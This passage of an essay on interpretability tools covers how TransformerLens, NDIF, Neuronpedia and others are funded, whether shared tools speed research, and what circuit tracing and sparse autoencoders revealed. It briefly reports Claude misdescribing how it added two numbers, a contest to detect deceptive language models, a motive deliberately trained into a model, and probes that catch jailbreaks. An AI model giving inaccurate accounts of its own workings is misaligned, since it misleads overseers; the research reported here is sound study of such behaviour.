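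TransformerLens is the strongest evidence that a small group can do major engineering, but it also shows how slow the work can be with few people. In 2024, Meyer hoped to address the shortage of supported models within a year, and he listed a wrapper for Hugging Face models as one possible solution. A part-time maintainer, his successor and volunteers eventually built the wrapper, which ended the need to rewrite every new architecture. It came out about two years after Meyer suggested it. A full-time team might have finished sooner, but it might also have chosen one of Meyer's other two ideas, a plug-in system or a better way to configure the existing code, and still have had to rewrite each new architecture.

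## Who pays for tools, and the case for and against paying

A full-time team for TransformerLens would have needed steady funding, which few interpretability tools have. NDIF has a four-year government grant. TransformerLens, SAELens and Neuronpedia have been funded partly by private donations, some of them smaller than a software engineer's monthly pay.

### Public money for NDIF

In 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for NDIF. The aim was to let US researchers see the internal computations of very large models, which nothing in academia then allowed. The award runs from May 2024 to April 2028, according to the record copied in HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. The $9 million is a planned total, which NSF commits in stages. It had committed $1.6 million at the start and $6.2 million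 in all by August 2025.

The computing comes from DeltaAI, a University of Illinois cluster in NSF's computing portfolio, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. Northeastern's award includes no plan to pass money to other institutions, so the public cost of that computing probably comes on top of the $9 million.

In Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence*, Arjun Guha, one of the project's leaders, gives the cost of the hardware and the lack of suitable software as reasons for the grant. A university with plenty of GPUs would still lack the software.

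### Small grants for TransformerLens, SAELens and Neuronpedia

In 2025 Bryce Meyer asked on Manifund for $10,000 to spend two months on the wrapper that became TransformerLens 3, plus $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring. His full goal was $30,000, which would have let him manage the library for the rest of the year. Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens and now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had suggested that Meyer apply and gave the first $13,000. Nanda is one of Manifund's regrantors, who receive budgets to give away on their own judgement. He declared a conflict of interest because several of his projects would benefit from the work, though he would not gain financially.

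Meyer later reported that he had funding for full-time development until the end of the year. He stepped back the following February. No public source connects the two events, but the maintainer of a widely used library had his pay secured for only months at a time.

Nanda also gave $6,800 to SAELens and other Decode Research projects. His public record, Manifund's *Neel Nanda*, lists $55,000 for four to six months of independent research on improving sparse autoencoders. Of the nearly $590,000 he had given away, about $24,000, or 4%, went to the two libraries and to a project training open-source autoencoders. That share is low for someone who thinks highly of tools, perhaps partly because their maintainers asked for little.

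In early 2024 Johnny Lin asked on Manifund for $250,000 to run Neuronpedia for a year (*Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*). He expected to pay about $90,000 in taxes, $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and $3,000 a month for contractors and other help, leaving $5,000 to $7,000 a month to live on. He called this close to the minimum. His earlier grants had run out by then, and he was paying the bills himself.

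One of those earlier grants was $2,500 from Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, for the website Lin had already built. Chen thought the same work would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 at market rates. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charity that makes small grants to individuals and new projects, later funded Neuronpedia. By March 2025 Lin was also thanking two other AI safety funders, AISTOF and the Survival & Flourishing Fund, but he didn't publish how much they gave.

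Decode Research also applied through Manifund for a grant to spend entirely on computing. It wanted to make 40 million feature dashboards, with automatic labels, for Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries, and had finished about 20% when it applied. Nanda expected to pay for at least part of the rest. The proposal says the two sides had agreed on an amount but doesn't give it.

Funders thanked together in a project's acknowledgements may get their money from the same source. According to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF, 2023), about 45% of its income in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. When money for such projects became scarcer late that year, LTFF raised its standards to a level that would have ruled out 28% of its earlier 2022 grants. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 overview based partly on guesses, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave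 $400 million to AI safety in 2025, compared with $6 million through Manifund. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding interpretability, small funders would struggle to replace its money.

### Programmes that mostly pay for research

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical AI safety research and planned to spend about $40 million over five months. Its list of 21 research areas included interpretability benchmarks but not libraries, hosting or maintenance. Open Philanthropy also offered to pay for computing and to support existing non-profits, so a tooling group could have applied if it presented its work as research in one of the listed areas.

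Open Philanthropy also recommended $737,000 over two years for a group led by Atticus Geiger, one of the creators of the MIB benchmark. The money is for interpretability research, open-source course materials and mentoring. Researchers often write software as part of their work, but they don't have to maintain it for others.

The US government may soon become a bigger funder. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DARPA, the US military's research agency, to lead a programme on interpretability, AI control and resistance to attack. DARPA and NSF launched the resulting programme, AI Forge, in June 2026. A forum of universities, AI companies and government agencies will choose and fund university projects. The programme's founding report, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), sets five challenges in interpretability, including scaling up causal methods, automating explanations and tracing why an AI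 agent took a particular series of actions.

AI Forge's awards should range from about $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to a year, according to EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*. Even the smallest would be more than fifty times what Nanda gave TransformerLens. Participants will have to share the results with one another, preferably under open-source licences. That could produce useful tools, but it is unclear who will maintain them after the awards end.

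Universities sent nearly 130 responses to the programme's request for information, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* website. The application portal, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, already lists a second set of challenges. Neither site lists any funded projects yet.

The code for vLLM-Lens is in a UK government repository, which suggests that public money paid for at least some of the work.

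### Investment in Goodfire

Goodfire has raised far more than any of these grants provided. Its $50 million round in 2025 included money from Anthropic, and Goodfire said in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* that it would use the money for research and to develop Ember, a platform it was building with customers. It raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

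Goodfire's two rounds together come to more than twenty times NDIF's grant, but the investment and the grant shouldn't be added together. Investors bought part of a company and expect a return, so Goodfire has to sell something. It does share some of its work, including its part in the joint study of circuits. Its success with investors is good evidence that interpretability software can attract money when customers might pay for it, but a free library has no such customers.

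### What the money was supposed to achieve

Funders and applicants usually stated what they would build, and less often how anyone would know whether it had helped.

| Grant, request or programme | Stated goal |
|---|---|
| NSF's $9 million for NDIF | Host the largest open models, build a software library and train researchers across the country |
| Nanda's $13,000 for TransformerLens | Reach a beta version in two months, then release version 3.0 after testing |
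| Lin's request for $250,000 | Publish two technical notes, each with three case studies of research that Neuronpedia had accelerated |
| Gemma Scope dashboards | Make 40 million dashboards and label the features |
| AI Forge | Develop new techniques and a lasting partnership built on "shared tools, common standards" and credible benchmarks |

The public description of NDIF's award includes no targets for users, experiments or waiting times. Meyer delivered what he had promised for TransformerLens. He reported that the beta covered 90% of what people did with version 2 and could in theory load almost 5,000 models, up from 200. The full release followed in April 2026. But a funded project can meet a target like this without making anyone's research faster.

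Lin's case studies came closest to measuring speed, but they would have been weak evidence because a tool's developers can choose the projects where it worked best. LTFF may also have funded Neuronpedia on different terms from those in his request.

Schmidt Sciences, a foundation, has designed a stricter test, in which it will fund academic and non-profit teams to compete at detecting deception by language models. The teams won't know in advance which deceptive behaviours to look for, so they can't adjust their tools to fit a known answer. The contest will measure whether a tool reveals something true about a model, which release dates and dashboard counts don't show.

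### The public-good argument

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and the provider can't easily keep anyone from using it. Free software fits this description well, while NDIF's servers fit it less well because users have to take turns. People can use a public good whether or not they help pay for it, so they have an incentive to leave the paying to others.

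Suppose a library costs $100,000 a year to maintain, and 50 research groups each save $5,000 a year by using it. The groups save $250,000 between them, but none of them would spend $100,000 to save $5,000. In general, if n groups each gain b and the cost is c, nobody pays alone when

b < c < n × b

even though paying would leave the groups better off overall. The groups could share the cost, but each would be tempted to leave it to the other 49. A funder who pays the $100,000 creates a net gain of $150,000. Academic credit makes the problem worse, according to this argument, because a researcher advances by publishing papers and gets little for fixing other people's software.

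The argument depends on many groups needing the same tool, and many clearly do need access libraries. Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, who commented in support of Meyer's request, counted more than 500 public code repositories that depended on TransformerLens, including some from Meta and Redwood Research. The count probably includes abandoned projects, but even a fraction of it would show that the need is shared. The argument is much weaker for code written for a single paper.

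Whether a group gains enough from a tool to build it alone depends on the group's size. Anthropic gained enough from Garçon to build it without outside help, but a philosophy department or a two-person lab would not. Nanda therefore defended his grant as a way to speed up people outside the big organisations, which is a narrower claim than saying the whole field would otherwise lack tools.

The point about academic credit is only partly right, because researchers can publish a tool as a paper, as the developers of NNsight, nnterp and SAEBench did. But they can't easily publish maintenance, such as a bug fix three years later. The argument therefore supports paying for maintenance more than for new tools, yet much of the money goes to new work. Nanda's grant to TransformerLens paid for a redesign, and AI Forge will pay for one-year projects.

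Funding a tool also prevents duplicated work only if people use it. The Murano and CircuitKIT teams both built on existing access libraries, so neither had to repeat the work of supporting every new model, although the overlap between their tools looks like a failure of coordination.

### Methods become obsolete

Interpretability changes quickly, so a funder can pay for a polished tool that nobody wants a year later. A visitor to the original funding page for Neuronpedia's game asked whether a language model could write the labels instead. Lin replied that GPT-4's labels weren't good enough, but language models now write nearly all of the site's labels.

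Chen had funded the site while admitting that he didn't know whether it would help AI safety. He later called the grant one of his most prescient. The game was gone by then, but Lin had reused its infrastructure and said that this, along with what he had learned, let him build the research platform much faster. This is a single grant that its funder remembers fondly, so it is weak evidence of how often obsolete tools leave something useful behind.

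The risk also differs between kinds of tool. Researchers needed to read activations for patching in 2022 and still need to for natural language autoencoders in 2026, but dictionaries are tied to particular models. It therefore makes sense to support access libraries for years at a time and to pay for dictionaries and dashboards in smaller batches.

### Companies release tools anyway

The objection is strongest for the most expensive artefacts. Google gave away Gemma Scope 2, so a charity that had paid to train the same dictionaries would have wasted most of that money.

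But companies release what suits them and may not maintain it, as with Anthropic's HeadVis. Even Gemma Scope relied on a small non-profit to make its features easy to browse, and a donor had to cover the non-profit's computing costs. DARPA makes a related argument for AI Forge, saying that companies underfund problems with no immediate commercial payoff. DARPA has national security in mind, but the argument also applies to fixing a four-year-old code notebook. A funder can get a lot for its money by funding what a company's release lacks, provided it waits to see what the company publishes.

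### Researchers or computing instead

Money spent on a maintainer could have paid a researcher, and the two grants from Nanda allow a rough comparison. If the $55,000 for autoencoder research went mainly on one person's pay, a researcher costs about $9,000 to $14,000 a month, and the $13,000 for TransformerLens would have bought four to six weeks of research. The grant makes up for that lost research if the library saves its users at least as much time in total, which is half an hour or less for each of 500 repositories. Sparing one user an afternoon of tracking down a renamed layer would save as much time as is needed from several repositories.

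This calculation somewhat overstates the case for the grant, because the $13,000 paid for only part of the work on version 3. It also assumes that an hour saved for the average user is worth as much as an hour of work by the researcher Nanda might have hired. But the grant still looks worthwhile, because users would need to save so little time to justify it.

NDIF has to produce more value to justify its funding, because its $9 million works out at $2.25 million a year, enough to pay about 14 to 20 researchers at the same rates. Much of that value should come from experiments that its users couldn't otherwise have run, which are hard to put a price on. Giving each lab money for computing instead isn't clearly better, because the labs would lose the savings from sharing one copy of a model. A lab with one very long experiment might still do better with its own GPUs.

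These comparisons also assume that the work wouldn't have happened without the grant. Lin's website existed before Chen's $2,500 grant, though the money may have encouraged him to continue. Meyer had finished a proof of concept for the wrapper before he asked for money, and he might have completed the rest in his spare time. In that case the grant bought an earlier release, and its value depends on how much time researchers would have lost waiting. As AI agents make code cheaper to write, a funder may get more from paying somebody to review and test it than to write it.

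## Evidence on whether shared tools make research faster

The case for the TransformerLens grant relied on a guess about how much time the library saves its users. The best way to replace that guess with evidence is to measure the time from asking a question to having a checked answer, including any wait for a library to support the model.

### How much one faster step can save

Suppose a tool affects a share p of a project's time and makes that part s times as fast. If the project used to take time T, it now takes (1 − p)T + pT/s. Dividing the old time by the new gives the speed-up of the whole project:

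S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. These inputs are only illustrative:

| Share of the project affected | Tool twice as fast | Tool five times as fast | Tool infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| p = 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| p = 0.8 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 5 |

If a tool makes part of a 50-day project five times as fast, the project takes 30 days when that part is half the work and 42 days when it is a fifth. Doubling the speed of 80% of the work would also cut the project to 30 days.

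Nobody seems to have published a record of how interpretability researchers divide their time, so the value of p is unknown. Circuit tracing gives a rough idea for one kind of work. Software computes a graph in minutes, and people then spend hours reading it. If the computing takes two minutes and the reading takes three hours, p is about 0.01 for the computing, and making it instantaneous would save about 1% of the total time. A better viewer could save much more by speeding up the reading.

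Waiting can make p large. If a researcher waits four weeks for someone to add a model to a library and then works for six, the wait is 40% of the project. A ready-made adapter removes the wait and cuts the project from ten weeks to six, a speed-up of 1.67, even if it doesn't make the six weeks of work any faster.

S is also an upper bound, because the formula leaves out any time the tool adds elsewhere. Researchers have to learn the library, and they sometimes lose days to its bugs. In the 50-day project where the tool affects a fifth of the work, it saves eight days, so one silent error that takes eight days to find would cancel the gain.

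The formula also can't be usefully applied to an experiment that a researcher couldn't otherwise have run. Someone with only a laptop would never finish a patching experiment on a 405-billion-parameter model, so there is no old time to divide by. A remote inference service makes the experiment possible for that person, which is a different benefit from speed.

### Usage counts

The best-known usage figure is a 2025 count of over 500 public code repositories that relied on TransformerLens, including some from METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour. The figure comes from a Manifund commenter who was urging people to donate to the library, but anyone can check the count.

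The count of 500 groups is good evidence that the library was adopted but weak evidence that it made research faster. The count would be the same whether the library saved each user an hour or a month. The time saved also depends on what those groups would have done without the library. Some would have written their own hooks in an afternoon, while others might have dropped the project.

Teaching can also raise the count. ARENA, a popular course in AI safety research, uses TransformerLens in its exercises, and people tend to keep using the first library they learn. They would probably do so even if a rival were slightly faster, though having more users does make it easier to get help with the library. The count leaves out private code, so it could understate use.

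### Testimony

People who know these tools well say they help. Neel Nanda defended his grant as a way to speed up outsiders' work, and wrote on Manifund that he had often heard complaints about the problem Meyer wanted to fix. Callum McDougall, who wrote ARENA's interpretability exercises, called TransformerLens invaluable to the course, to himself and to many people he knew.

Both have an interest in the library. Nanda created it and was funding the work, and McDougall would presumably have to rewrite his exercises if nobody maintained it. But Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank him for also writing ARENA's NNsight tutorial, so he isn't tied to one library. These interests are hard to separate from expertise, because most people who have watched many beginners struggle with a library either made it or teach it.

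A bigger problem is that a funding page attracts comments from supporters, while someone who tried TransformerLens and went back to plain PyTorch has little reason to visit it. Neither Nanda nor McDougall said how many hours TransformerLens saved them.

The account of Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool, is more informative because it describes researchers choosing the tool when they had an alternative. Elhage and colleagues came to use it even for models they could have run in an ordinary notebook, partly for its consistent interface and partly for its shorter "time to first plot". Other teams at Anthropic also began using it for occasional exploration.

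People rarely keep using an inconvenient tool when they have a working alternative, so Garçon's continued use suggests that it saved its users some time, but doesn't show how much. The builders were also among the main users and already knew how it worked. A newcomer would have had to learn the system first.

### What runtime benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks provide precise numbers that testimony lacks, but only for a small part of the research. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared how long four access libraries took to load a model and to patch one batch of prompts. Their results give a value of s in the formula for those two steps, but no value of p.

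The test began with working code, so it left out the time a researcher spends learning the library and finding bugs. It also compared libraries only with one another, not with plain PyTorch hooks. So even for patching, it can't show how much time a library saves over using none.

### The survey of 184 papers

If missing infrastructure holds researchers back, it should affect which models they study. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked for this effect in the literature. They started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of interpretability research and removed surveys, tutorials, library reports, works published before 2019 and works without experiments on models. They also removed papers that studied only closed models, custom models or models other than transformers, which left 184 papers.

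For each paper, they recorded the largest open-weight model in it and that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in subjects such as law and medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. They took the scores from two public leaderboards. When a model appeared on both, they averaged its two scores. For the few models on neither, mostly older ones, they used the score of a model of similar size.

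In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, the largest model studied was no larger than one that scored below 40%, although more capable open-weight models had come out by then. The median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times as large by 2024.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that the gap isn't only due to a lack of capable models and "may also be due to" engineering and infrastructure. The hedge is appropriate. If large models are hard to run, researchers will keep using small ones, so the survey fits their explanation. It fits several others too:

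- Small models are easier to explain. A researcher who wants to identify every part of a circuit has good scientific reasons to choose GPT-2 small.
- Researchers want to compare results. Much of the earlier work on the Mary-and-John task used GPT-2 small, so a new method is easiest to judge on that model.
- Research takes time. A paper published in mid-2023 may report experiments from 2022.
- Reviews tend to cite papers that introduced a method, and people often try a new method on a small model first. The 184 papers may therefore overstate how common small models were.

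Anthropic's work supports the first explanation. Elhage and colleagues already had Garçon and could study the company's largest models, but the mathematical study they released alongside their description of Garçon covered transformers with at most two layers.

The 40% line is also a poor test of the barrier that NDIF removes. Mistral 7B came out in September 2023, scored about 60% on MMLU and fits on a single GPU. From then on, researchers could study a model well above 40% without splitting it across machines, so a paper that only studied models below the line must have done so for some other reason. The researcher's usual library may not have supported the newer model yet, which would also be an infrastructure barrier, but one that is easier to remove. The growing gap in model size is better evidence for NDIF's case, though here too researchers may simply have preferred smaller models.

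The survey stops in 2024, before most researchers could have used NDIF. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues released their code and data, so someone could extend the survey. A new count would need a threshold higher than 40%, because small models have improved so much that the share of papers using models below 40% could fall without anyone moving to a larger model. Asking researchers why they chose their models would probably explain more than another count.

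### Cell lines in a public collection

Economists have also measured what happens when shared resources in biology become easier to obtain. Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied biological resource centres, which store cells and microorganisms, check their identity and send them to any qualified laboratory. Without such a centre, a biologist usually has to ask the scientist who made the cells, who may be a rival, may have lost the sample or may send the wrong one. HeLa, a vigorous line of cancer cells, turned out to have contaminated dozens of cell lines that researchers used in the 1970s, which cast doubt on decades of cancer research.

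Simply comparing materials inside and outside a centre would exaggerate the centre's value, because good materials are more likely to end up there. Furman and Stern therefore used three collections that had moved into a centre for reasons unrelated to their quality. Two moved to the American Type Culture Collection, the largest such centre, in the early 1980s because the institutes that held them had funding problems. The third began moving in 1994, when the scientist who ran it changed jobs.

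They linked the materials to 108 published articles, paired each article with a similar one, usually from the same journal and year, and compared how their citations changed. Suppose, for example, that an article gets 10 citations a year before its cells move and 12 a year afterwards, while its partner's citations fall from 5 to 4 a year, as they usually do when an article ages. The first article's citations changed by a factor of 1.2 and its partner's by 0.8, so the estimated effect of the move is 1.2/0.8 = 1.5, or 50% more citations.

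The real estimates ranged from 57% to 135%, depending on the statistical model. In one model, articles whose materials were transferred got 112% more citations than the articles they were paired with for reasons other than the move, and the move added more than 70%. Comparing only total citations would therefore have attributed the effect of selection to the centre as well.

Furman and Stern checked several other explanations:

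- Citations might already have been climbing before the move. They found no clear upward trend in the nine years before it, apart from a small and uncertain rise two to three years ahead.
- Scientists might merely have switched from one article or cell line to a close substitute. In that case, related articles by the same scientists should have lost citations, but they gained some.
- The paired articles might have been a poor match. The effect remained when Furman and Stern dropped them and used only differences in timing among the transferred materials.

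The benefit grew from about 40% soon after the move to more than 125% ten years later. It was also larger for articles in less prestigious journals, where readers have less reason to trust the original work. MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports increases of 116% for lesser-known journals and 70% for leading ones, although the difference was only marginally significant. This suggests that researchers value the centre for checking materials as well as delivering them.

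### Engineered mice

A second study examined legal access to research tools. Researchers had engineered thousands of kinds of mice to mimic human diseases, but DuPont controlled broad patents on two important tools, the Oncomouse and Cre-lox. According to lecture slides from the Collège de France, the company imposed strict licences even on academics and demanded a share of revenue from later discoveries. Agreements with the US National Institutes of Health relaxed these terms for academic researchers in the late 1990s. Other kinds of engineered mice had always been freely available.

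*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared articles about the two groups of mice before and after the agreements. Follow-on research increased significantly for the mice whose terms were relaxed, and much of the increase came from researchers trying more varied lines of research. According to AcaWiki's summary of the study, most of the extra citations came from researchers who had not cited that mouse article before. Easier access didn't discourage scientists from creating new mice, according to the published abstract.

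### What carries over to interpretability tools

Both studies show that access to a research resource can change how much other people build on it, even after allowing for the quality of the original work. The cell-line study is especially relevant to maintained software because its materials were already available before they moved, so it measures the benefit of a reliable institution over informal sharing. The difference is similar in interpretability between code that a researcher posts with a paper and a library that someone tests and updates. A contaminated cell line also resembles a silent bug, because the experiment runs normally but produces a result about the wrong thing.

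The size of the effect doesn't carry over to interpretability software, because a programmer can rewrite a hook, and AI agents make that easier every year, whereas a biologist can't recreate a particular tumour cell line. Trained dictionaries of features are a closer match for cell lines, since they are expensive to recreate and other papers depend on the exact dictionary. But most of the benefit of the cell collections came years later, and researchers may have stopped using a language model, and any dictionary trained on it, long before ten years have passed.

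The mouse study is more relevant to closed models than to open-source software, which has no comparable restrictions to remove. DuPont's licences kept people from using mice that already existed, much as Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions keep outsiders from studying the activations of Claude and GPT. The study suggests that if a company opened its models' internals to academics, newcomers would try directions the company's own researchers hadn't.

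Neither study measured how long research took. Citations could double because twice as many people took up a subject, even if each project took as long as before. A funder who wants more research would still welcome that, but it wouldn't show that research had become faster.

### A test using model families

The same method could work for access libraries. When TransformerLens adds support for a family of models, someone could count the papers on that family's internals before and after, and compare them with papers on a similar family that the library doesn't support. The estimated effect would be

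(papers after / papers before, supported family) ÷ (papers after / papers before, unsupported family)

Suppose papers on the supported family rise from 10 a year to 24, while papers on the other family rise from 10 to 16. The estimated effect of support is 2.4/1.6 = 1.5, or 50% more papers. A real study would use many families, allow for the age of each model, and leave out the first few months after support arrives, since work on papers that appear then probably began before it.

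The main threat to this comparison is that some models are more popular than others. When a popular model is released, users ask the library's maintainers to support it, and researchers start writing papers about it. Papers would therefore increase after support arrived even if none of the researchers used the library. The problem is worse because support tends to arrive in the months after a release, when interest in the model is growing anyway.

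To guard against this, a researcher could also count papers that study only a model's outputs, which need no access library. If their number also grows by a factor of 2.4 for the supported family and 1.6 for the other, popularity explains the whole difference. If it grows equally for both families, the library becomes a more likely explanation for the extra papers on internals. The researcher could also read the code published with each paper to see which library it used.

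An even better test would use families that gained support for reasons unrelated to their popularity, as the cell lines did when their keeper changed jobs. TransformerLens 3 comes close to providing this, because it added thousands of models at once. Many gained support only because they shared an architecture with others, and probably few had users asking for them. But obscure models may attract hardly any papers with or without a library, so the test could miss a benefit that exists for popular ones.

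Switching between families could instead inflate the result. If support only persuades researchers to choose one family over another, papers on the supported family might rise from 10 to 14 while papers on the other fall from 10 to 6. The formula gives 1.4/0.6, an increase of 133%, although the total is still 20 papers. The study should therefore report the total for similar families along with the ratio.

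NNsight also complicates the comparison because it already works with any PyTorch model. Researchers can use it to study model families that TransformerLens doesn't support, so a small effect might mean only that NNsight is a good substitute. Such an effect would be weak evidence of what researchers would lose if neither library existed.

Past release dates are public, so somebody could start with the families that versions 1 and 2 added one at a time. It is too early to do this for version 3, which came out only about six months ago, because many of the projects it made easier won't have led to a paper yet.

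A count of papers would not show how long the research took. The time between a model's release and the first paper on its internals is a better measure, but it includes the weeks before anyone became interested. Measuring S directly would require an experiment in which researchers all get the same question about an unfamiliar model, with half randomly assigned to use a shared library and the other half plain PyTorch. Each researcher would be timed until an independent reviewer accepted the answer. If the participants also logged what they were doing each hour, the experiment would supply the missing values of p.

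## What the tools have revealed about models, and where they fell short

A timed experiment could show that shared tools get researchers to an answer sooner, but not whether they needed the tools to find it or whether the answer was useful. To judge that, it helps to examine how researchers tested particular findings and whether a simpler method would have found the same thing.

### The features of Claude 3 Sonnet

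In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic showed that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could extract features from a full-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The team had previously extracted clean features from a model with a single layer, but many people had doubted that the method would work on a full-sized one. They found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and errors in code. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to pictures of it, although the SAEs had been trained only on text.

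The researchers checked the labels in two ways. Claude 3 Opus rated how well passages matched a feature's label on a scale from 0 to 3, where 3 meant the feature cleanly identified the text. The researchers also changed a feature's strength and looked for a matching change in the model's output.

The SAE produced a long list of concepts in Claude that nobody had named in advance. Someone who already suspected that Claude had a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge could have looked for it without an SAE, using only an access library to compare activations on texts that do and don't mention the bridge. The list included concepts related to deception and power-seeking, but Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into those, since a model that represents lying doesn't necessarily lie. The list also had gaps, because rarer concepts needed bigger dictionaries.

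### A rhyme chosen in advance

The 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku traced how features combine to produce an answer. In one experiment, the model was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph led back from "rabbit" to the line break, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to improvise, waiting until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense.

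An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the idea on Claude itself:

1. At the line break, they suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green" from another poem. This changed which last word was likely. The same change at other tokens had no effect.
2. They traced the word "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features at the line break had promoted features for comparisons, which led to "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the wording shifted to prepare for "habit".
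3. They inserted a plan for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases.

In the third test, the model rewrote the line to fit its new ending. For example, a line about moonlight illuminating "the peaceful night" became one about "the path of a lone white rabbit".

This is some of the best evidence circuit tracing has produced, because it contradicted what the researchers expected and the interventions changed the middle of the line as well as the end. But the team found planned words in only about half of the poems it examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed the relevant features.

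Other researchers had already seen signs of planning in language models, so the general idea didn't depend on attribution graphs. But it is hard to tell a planned rhyme from a well-improvised one just by reading Claude's poems, and the graph showed researchers where to look for the plan. Once someone suspects that it is at the line break, they can also look for it with a probe and test it by steering.

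In another case, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude wrongly described how it had added 36 and 59. When asked, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the graph showed two parallel calculations, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit.

### What other groups found with open tools

*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, August 2025), a joint study by five organisations, collects early attempts to repeat and extend this work on open-weight models.

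| Model | Behaviour | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Naming the capital of the state containing Dallas | A "Texas" step, along with direct paths from "Dallas" to "Austin" |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Continuing ambiguous openings such as "Because the suspect changed the file" | Features that track where a clause ends; changing them changed the continuation |
| GPT-2 | Completing "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year | Features for narrow ranges of years, and others that promote high numbers whatever the input |

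The Gemma result closely matches Anthropic's, with the same mixture of two-step reasoning and shortcuts, so the method works outside the company, on a model that anyone can download. The behaviours were often less interesting than Haiku's because the models were much smaller. The confirmation is also only partly independent, because Anthropic's researchers helped write the review and the groups used the same kind of replacement model, which could lead them all to the same mistake.

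The GPT-2 result is more revealing because Hanna and others had already studied that behaviour with different methods. Goodfire's graph differed somewhat from their findings, with many features that responded only to particular years. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help the model find a later year. The review attributes the narrowness of the features partly to transcoder training, which rewards using few features at a time.

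A similar doubt applies to the addition result. Other researchers have found evidence that transformers arrange numbers in a helix and add them with trigonometry. To see how this could work for the last digit, imagine the ten digits around a circle, 36 degrees apart. The digit 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5. A transcoder can break such a circle into separate features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and lose the fact that 6 is next to 7. The result looks like a lookup table even if the model is rotating points around a circle.

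The graph might therefore predict the right answer on every prompt while misdescribing how the model reaches it. Claude's claim that it carries the 1 looks doubtful whichever account of the method is right. A graph also covers only one prompt. It can show how the model adds 57 and 39, but a researcher has to compare many graphs to learn how it adds any two numbers.

The groups found that cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic had chosen, generally beat ordinary ones, though not dramatically. They also found that shuffling the training data, as Anthropic had done, made training more stable but barely affected the final result. If this holds for larger models, some groups can skip shuffling, which once took Anthropic days.

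Tools contributed in different ways to two 2026 results covered earlier. Researchers could have used any access library to find the range of years that the line-width head responds to, but without HeadVis they might not have looked at the head's other functions. Natural language autoencoders detected a motive that Anthropic had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, but the researchers already knew about the motive, so they were testing the tool more than learning about the model.

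### Why sparse autoencoders lost to simple probes

Early reports on SAEs were mostly encouraging. Researchers used them to remove bias from a classifier, to find undesirable features in a model that scores answers, and to stop a model from writing a certain kind of code. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) points out that each of these studies examined a single example, that some compared SAEs with weak alternatives, and that surprisingly few papers reported failures.

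The obvious alternative is a linear probe. Given an activation x, it calculates

score = w · x + b

and training chooses w and b from labelled examples. An SAE probe uses the strengths of at most k features instead:

score = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + ⋯ + c_k f_k + b

While a feature is active, its strength is a weighted sum of the entries of x plus a constant. So as long as the same features stay active, the SAE probe is a linear probe that can use only the k directions selected from the dictionary. Because features switch on and off between examples, the SAE probe can sometimes separate classes across a whole dataset that no single linear probe could. Researchers hoped that the restriction to a few features would help on new kinds of data. For example, if most of the harmful prompts in the training set are long, an ordinary probe might partly learn to detect length and then miss a short harmful prompt.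 A probe restricted to a few meaningful features might avoid this mistake.

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea by training probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. On jailbreaks that weren't in the training data, ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, and the SAE probes did worse. The ordinary probes also took little compute. Because of this and parallel work, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

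*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of probe on many datasets and under several difficult conditions. On average, ordinary logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, performed better under every condition. Simple methods also did about as well as SAEs at spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets, two uses for which SAEs had looked promising. Two of the five researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind post, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

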